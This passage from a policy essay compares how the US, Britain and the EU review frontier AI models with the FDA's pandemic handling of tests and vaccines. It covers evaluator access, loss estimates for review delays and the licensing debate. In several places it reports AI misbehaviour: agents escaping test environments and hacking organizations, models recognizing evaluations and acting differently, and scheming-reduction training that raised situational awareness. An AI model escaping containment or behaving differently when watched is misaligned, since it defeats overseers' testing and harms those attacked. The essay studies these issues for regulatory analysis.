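Academic researchers have found the exemption narrower than they expected. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who post their models and code on public platforms may become liable under the Act. So a small university team that publishes its work could have duties that a large company avoids by testing in private, even if the company's test is far more dangerous. The drafters probably did not intend this result.

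If the exemption covers the escapes, the Commission will have only weak powers over the stage at which these two incidents happened, despite its strong powers over models on sale. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies, which could take years. Even so, the requests for information have already made the companies explain their safeguards to a regulator that can fine them for misleading answers.

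### The six predictions in Britain and Europe

Britain's experience partly supports the prediction that a sole evaluator becomes a single point of failure. AISI is the only British body that tests frontier models before release, and one request from Washington cut off its access to new ones. The institute kept working, so the weak point was that access. The AI Office is the only body that enforces the European rules for these models, but it has not yet had a comparable disruption.

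Nobody can yet judge the prediction that regulators will drop reviews under pressure, because neither Britain nor the EU had a compulsory review before release. The prediction that there will be more applications than staff can handle is also untested, because the British institute chooses which models to work on and the AI Office does not receive applications. The complaints about European resources suggest that the office would struggle with many investigations at once, but it has not opened any.

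The prediction about unpublished standards is that decisions will follow a company's standing with the government. The British institute makes no release decisions that politicians could influence, although American politics decided whether it saw new models. The EU has published its rules, and there is no sign that it has favoured or punished a company for political reasons. Both companies under scrutiny are American, but they are also the two that disclosed escapes, so their nationality is weak evidence of bias. A better test would be how the EU treats a European company after a similar incident.

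The companies disclosed the two escapes themselves, which is evidence against the prediction that regulators will learn of serious faults from outsiders. But the companies may have done so because the hacked organizations would have noticed anyway. Companies have less reason to disclose faults that harm nobody outside the company, so the prediction could still hold for those faults.

British testers had Mythos and Fable before release, which supports the prediction that existing agreements let evaluators start sooner. The September interruption shows that such agreements last only as long as the companies and the American government want them to. The European case is harder to interpret. The Commission gained its powers a year after the companies' duties began, and it sent its first requests within about ten weeks. That is quick for a Commission investigation but slow compared with AI companies,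 which release new models every few months.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong at the NSA, thin at CAISSI | Large specialist team | Mixed staff, outside panel |
| Legal power over models | No licensing law, but export controls can stop access | None | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict and fine |
| Independence | White House is taking more control | Part of a ministry, dependent on companies for access | Part of the Commission, with independent experts who can raise alerts |
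| Openness | Framework secret, CAISSI reports stopped | Publishes much of its research | Published rules, but companies' replies are not public |

Among the civilian bodies, the British institute knows the most about testing models, but it cannot compel anyone to do anything. The EU's AI Office can compel a great deal but has shown less ability to test models itself. The United States has both the expertise and the legal power, but its testers and the officials who can block a model do not always seem to act together, as the Fable 5 suspension suggested.

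The EU could borrow some of the expertise it lacks. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, and Virkkunen has called for national AI safety bodies to work together more closely. British testers could in principle advise on a European evaluation, which would give them legal access to a model that a company had withheld. But the rest of AISI's access depends on companies' goodwill, which it would risk losing if they began to treat it as part of a regulator.

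Independence is weak in all three systems, for different reasons. American evaluators answer to officials who have quarrelled publicly with one of the main companies. The British institute depends on the companies. The Commission is a political body that also negotiates with Washington over trade, and the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. The Commission's written rules give it some protection, because a company can challenge a fine in court, where the Commission has to defend its reasons.

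Openness is the easiest of the four to improve, since it needs no new law and little money. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister's office published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors had dated the day before. FDA staff published their findings on each COVID-19 vaccine before the agency's advisory committee voted. None of the three governments regularly does the same for AI models, so the public usually learns only what a company has chosen to disclose about its tests.

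## How far an AI model resembles a test or a vaccine

The six predictions rest on the assumption that examining a frontier model is similar enough to examining a virus test or a vaccine that agencies will fail in the same ways. The Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell give detailed reasons to doubt this in their 2024 paper. They set out the conditions that a product, its makers and its dangers must meet for approval regulation to work, and argue that drugs and medical devices largely meet them but frontier AI may not yet.

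### Where the two differ

A regulator has to know what it has approved. Every vial of Pfizer's vaccine was supposed to match those in the trial, so researchers could combine reports from millions of recipients. An AI model can change after a review, because its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either may alter what it can do. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were one underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic added another safeguard to Fable before restoring it. A regulator would have to decide whether these versions were one product or several. The CDC's test raised a milder version of this problem during the pandemic, because the agency had validated it with different reagents from the ones it shipped.

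The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI set out in advance which changes they may make and which would trigger a new review, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains. This suits a device with one purpose, but a frontier developer often can't predict what further training will produce. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, because any threshold for models soon goes out of date. Rules for companies could cover security and testing practices, though they would not settle whether a particular model is safe to release.

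The second problem is uncertainty about harm. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. People can name some dangers of AI but can't estimate how likely they are. Researchers had long worried that an agent might break out of its test environment, for example, but the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are too few to give a reliable rate.

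An AI model may also pose dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Vaccines can cause unexpected harm too, such as the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But doctors knew how rare such clots normally were, so six cases were enough to raise the alarm. AI regulators have few background rates to compare against.

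Harm from AI can also spread beyond the user. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the person who takes it, whereas someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never chose to use the model. Virus tests are somewhere in between, because an infectious person who gets a false negative may go back to work and infect others.

National approval is less effective for AI models than for tests. A poor test kit on sale in Ecuador did little harm to Americans, but people anywhere can use a model released abroad to attack American computers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also point out that a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, while thieves could copy a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to sell, so a regulator might need to approve large training runs as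 well as releases.

### When approval could work

The left column of the table lists the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell draw from medicine. The other two columns apply them to the vaccines and to frontier models in 2026.

| Condition | COVID-19 vaccines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | Fixed formula | Developers and customers keep changing it |
| Companies that a regulator can identify and inspect | A few manufacturers | A few leading developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
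| Tests that measure the risk | Large randomized trials | Tests that find some dangers but cannot rule them out |
| A way to check the testing | Records of individual participants | Mostly voluntary access, except in the EU |
| A way to detect unapproved activity | Hard to sell in secret on a large scale | Large training runs are visible to data centres, but modified and foreign models are harder to track |

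Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious of these gaps are the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and enforcement, which is hard even in medicine. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while CAISSI's budget would pay for about 40 people.

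Carpenter and Ezell do not think these gaps are permanent. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them before sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and clinical trials improved. AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. It would help if training costs kept the number of leading developers small. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst harms might come while regulators were still learning.

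*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that an AI approval scheme would have the agility older ones lack. The FDA's test templates are a reason for caution about this claim, because they kept changing while developers waited in the queue.

### Applications or base models

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style review suits AI applications, where a reviewer can ask whether a product works for a particular purpose. It rejects the analogy for base models, the general systems on which companies build applications, because they may have too many possible uses for anyone to list the harms in advance. For base models, the institute suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at minimum requiring clear documentation.

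The FDA's record supports the first half of this argument. The agency has authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, most are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined task and group of patients, and a doctor can eventually confirm whether its answer was right.

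The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable to reviewing the models themselves. The British research institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (also called base models) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous. It recommends requiring approval before a foundation model goes on sale, because that is the most obvious point where risks can multiply, and separate approval for high-risk applications. Outside auditors would test each model, and companies would report incidents after release.

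The institute also lists limitations. Compliance costs could favour large companies, regulators might depend too much on industry experts, and a review built for single-purpose devices could miss unexpected abilities. It wants a regulator funded on the scale of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff.

The choice depends on which harm a government is trying to prevent. Reviewing applications could catch a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but a hacker who uses a general model to attack a hospital will not submit anything for review. The danger of hacking prompted the American reviews of 2026, and only a check on the model or on who can use it addresses that danger directly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's gate therefore covers more of what worried officials, but it needs a test that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

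### Tests without known samples

A laboratory can check a virus test by running it on samples whose status it already knows. South Korea did this with 118 laboratories in one week. The FDA's minimum for antibody tests in May 2020 was only 105 samples.

Nobody has an equivalent set of models known to lack a dangerous ability. If testers get a model to break into a secure system, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may have used the wrong instructions, tools or budget. A failed attempt is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of treating any single round of tests as a lower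 bound on what a model may do in real use.

Some of the difficulty in testing AI models is practical. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that finding the best a model can do is expensive, and that testers cannot practically fix every incidental failure across hundreds of tasks. Standard tests can therefore understate ability, though they can also overstate it because test questions may resemble training material and real work is messier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, calls this problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk.

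Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. The paper defines three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send a model requests and read its replies but learn little else about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and the developer's full documentation. The FDA's vaccine reviewers had access closer to the highest level, since they could rerun the companies' analyses from the original records.

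Unlike a vaccine, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. It also describes OpenAI work in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

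*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives mixed evidence on how much it matters if a model suspects it is being tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed such suspicion and in 39% of those where it didn't. If it became suspicious in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, only slightly below 39%. If it recognized every test, evaluators would see 24%. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, and in one episode a model guessed that it was in a test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries showed no suspicion, though a summary could leave it out.

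Virus tests did not always have good reference samples either. When patient samples were scarce in February 2020, the FDA accepted samples spiked with viral material. AI evaluators could do something similar by training a model to hide a known ability and seeing whether their tests find it. This would show how well the tests detect that one kind of concealment. But real patient samples became plentiful within weeks and remained useful for later tests. A deliberately altered model may be much less useful for evaluating the next generation of models.

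*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that restricting who can use a model is a reasonable precaution if its developer cannot put an upper limit on what others will get it to do. It also recommends that developers publish test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, along with the conditions of the tests. Releases that nobody can recall, such as models anyone can download, need the most thorough testing beforehand.

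### Thirty days for a vaccine and for a model

The loss formula adds the benefit lost during a review to the harm expected from dangers the reviewers miss. The following example applies it to a vaccine and a frontier model, using invented numbers and counting each death as a $10 million loss.

- Vaccine: A delay costs 500 lives on the first day, and the daily cost doubles every two weeks. After a large trial, there is still a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 people.
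- Model: A delay costs $50 million a day. There is a 10% chance of a hidden danger that would do $50 billion of damage.
- Review: Every ten days of work halves the chance that the flaw or danger is still undetected.

The table gives the expected loss in billions of dollars. The last three rows each change the assumptions about the model.

| Case | Release at once | 10-day review | 30-day review |
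|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in a growing epidemic | 50 | 90 | 351 |
| Model with steady benefits | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Model, but tests can find only a quarter of dangers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Model with urgent benefits, so the daily cost of delay doubles every ten days | 5.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Model with urgent benefits, and defenders get 80% of them during the review | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

On these numbers, a 30-day review of the vaccine does seven times as much expected harm as releasing it immediately. Even a ten-day review would be worthwhile only if the chance of a serious flaw were above about 13%, as it might be for a vaccine that nobody had tested on thousands of people.

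The formula leaves out what companies do because they expect a review. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval regulation leads companies to test more, and that most of its cost comes from those experiments, not from the agency's decision. If the manufacturers had not expected an FDA decision, they might have run smaller trials that were much more likely to miss a flaw. The two FDA policies of March 16, 2020 suggest that this effect is real, since the one that required no application attracted most of the weak products.

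For a model with steady benefits, the 30-day review looks better than immediate release, but with these numbers that holds only if the tests can detect more than about a third of the dangers. Nobody knows whether current tests can, so measuring their detection rate matters more here than calculating the exact loss from a day's delay.

Urgent benefits can also reverse the answer. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws and attackers are getting better tools every week. Hospitals and power companies then lose more from each day without the model, as an unvaccinated population does in a growing epidemic. In that case, the best review in the example lasts about two weeks, and a 30-day review is worse than none.

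Letting defenders use the model during the review avoids most of that loss. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes licensing but treats early access for defenders as reasonable. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners' access, so defenders could wait a month for a model they need urgently. Overlapping the two periods would be better, as long as the defenders can keep the model secure. A leak from one of them could cause the harm that the review was meant to prevent.

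The estimate of $50 million a day is as uncertain as the estimate of harm. The AI Now Institute complains that policymakers focus on AI's safety and rarely ask for evidence of its benefits, whereas the FDA considers both. If a company argues for a shorter review because its model will save lives, regulators could ask it to show how many lives and how soon.

### Two arguments from the pandemic

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the pandemic as evidence against licensing AI, saying that FDA processes delayed testing "when speed mattered most". It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months many AI models stay in use.

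The argument is partly right. The FDA's rule that hospitals and universities needed permission for their own tests made the failure of the CDC's kit much worse. But the FDA had authorized that kit in a day, and South Korea tested quickly under a licensing rule at least as strict. The case against licensing is strongest when only one product has permission and the regulator has no fallback.

The comparison of timescales is weaker. Most of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug is spent on research and trials, and the FDA reviewed each of the first three COVID-19 vaccines in 23 days or less. A 30-day review would take 7% to 10% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. That is a substantial delay for a company in a close race, but far shorter than ten years.

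The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* reaches the same conclusion from the FDA's treatment of several drugs, without relying on the pandemic. It warns that officials would block lifesaving AI on a hunch. The FDA was cautious about home tests, but in the same year it was lenient on plasma, when the president was pressing for approval. An AI licensing agency might therefore be too lenient as well as too strict.

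The opposite argument is that the antibody tests show why AI needs licensing. Nobody prominent seems to have made it in full, though its parts are easy to find. According to RAPS's *CDER officials dissect early pandemic test guidance*, the FDA's device officials wrote that, knowing what they knew by 2021, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review. Pew Charitable Trusts used the pandemic to argue for stronger FDA powers over medical tests. *So, this is what deregulation looks like*, from the consumer group CSPI, treats the antibody episode as a lesson about deregulation in general.

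Supporters of an FDA for AI usually cite precedents other than tests or vaccines. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* relies on an older scandal, in which an untested medicine killed patients. A year later, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also wants an approval system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

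The antibody tests are only moderate evidence for licensing frontier models. Anyone could import a cheap kit and sell it, including companies that had sold scar lotion, and buyers couldn't judge its quality. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they have reputations to protect and already test their products. They are more like the large manufacturers of diagnostic tests, most of which waited for authorization even when they were allowed to sell earlier. A small trial with known samples could also have caught the worst antibody tests, but no such trial exists for a model's dangerous abilities. The episode is a better guide to the market for AI applications, where there are many small sellers and a reviewer can check whether a product does its job.

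CSPI also suggests that the two pandemic failures had a common cause. The press had just criticized the FDA for delaying the first diagnostic tests, and the agency was determined not to repeat the mistake when antibody tests arrived. American AI policy has changed direction at least as sharply. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance rejected European-style regulation of AI, and 16 months later the government used export controls that took two models offline worldwide for 18 days.

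The Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) imagines an America with a large drug industry and no FDA, where a company warns that its new cancer drug is lethal at a slightly higher dose. Officials hastily offer voluntary safety checks, and the company releases the drug without using them. The parable suggests that a government without a licensing law may still try to control a dangerous product, but without a prepared way to do so. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for options between those extremes. The FDA had several such options in 2020 and 2021, including warnings to doctors, limits on who could use a product, and short pauses.

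### Eight cases, most of them failures

The predictions come from eight pandemic cases, only two of which were clear successes, so it is easy to find patterns that mean nothing. If a feature has no effect on results and appears in four of the eight cases, the chance that it appears in both successes is 6 in 28, or about 21%. The earlier comparison looked at six features. If all six were irrelevant, independent and present in four cases each, the chance that at least one would appear in both successes is about 76%. If both successes share a feature, that is therefore weak evidence that it helped, unless there is also a good account of how, such as the way the FDA's lack of contact with laboratories hid the failure of the CDC's kit.

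Investigators also study failures more than successes. The CDC's faulty kit led to a legal inquiry, a scientific paper and an audit, while hundreds of tests that worked attracted far less attention. This can make an ordinary feature look dangerous. If 100 reviews take place without a public meeting of advisers and ten go badly, someone who reads only about those ten could blame the missing meeting, even though the other 90 went well.

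The evidence on the successes has a different bias, since some of the main accounts of South Korea's testing come from people who worked for the agencies involved.

The evidence on AI has the same problems. The suspension of Fable 5 drew far more attention than any review that ended without a dispute, although CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If the centre published even a short record of each evaluation, giving its length, its findings and any changes the developer made, researchers could compare troubled reviews with ordinary ones. A similar study of the pandemic could follow every test that the FDA received in a single month of 2020, whether or not anything went wrong.
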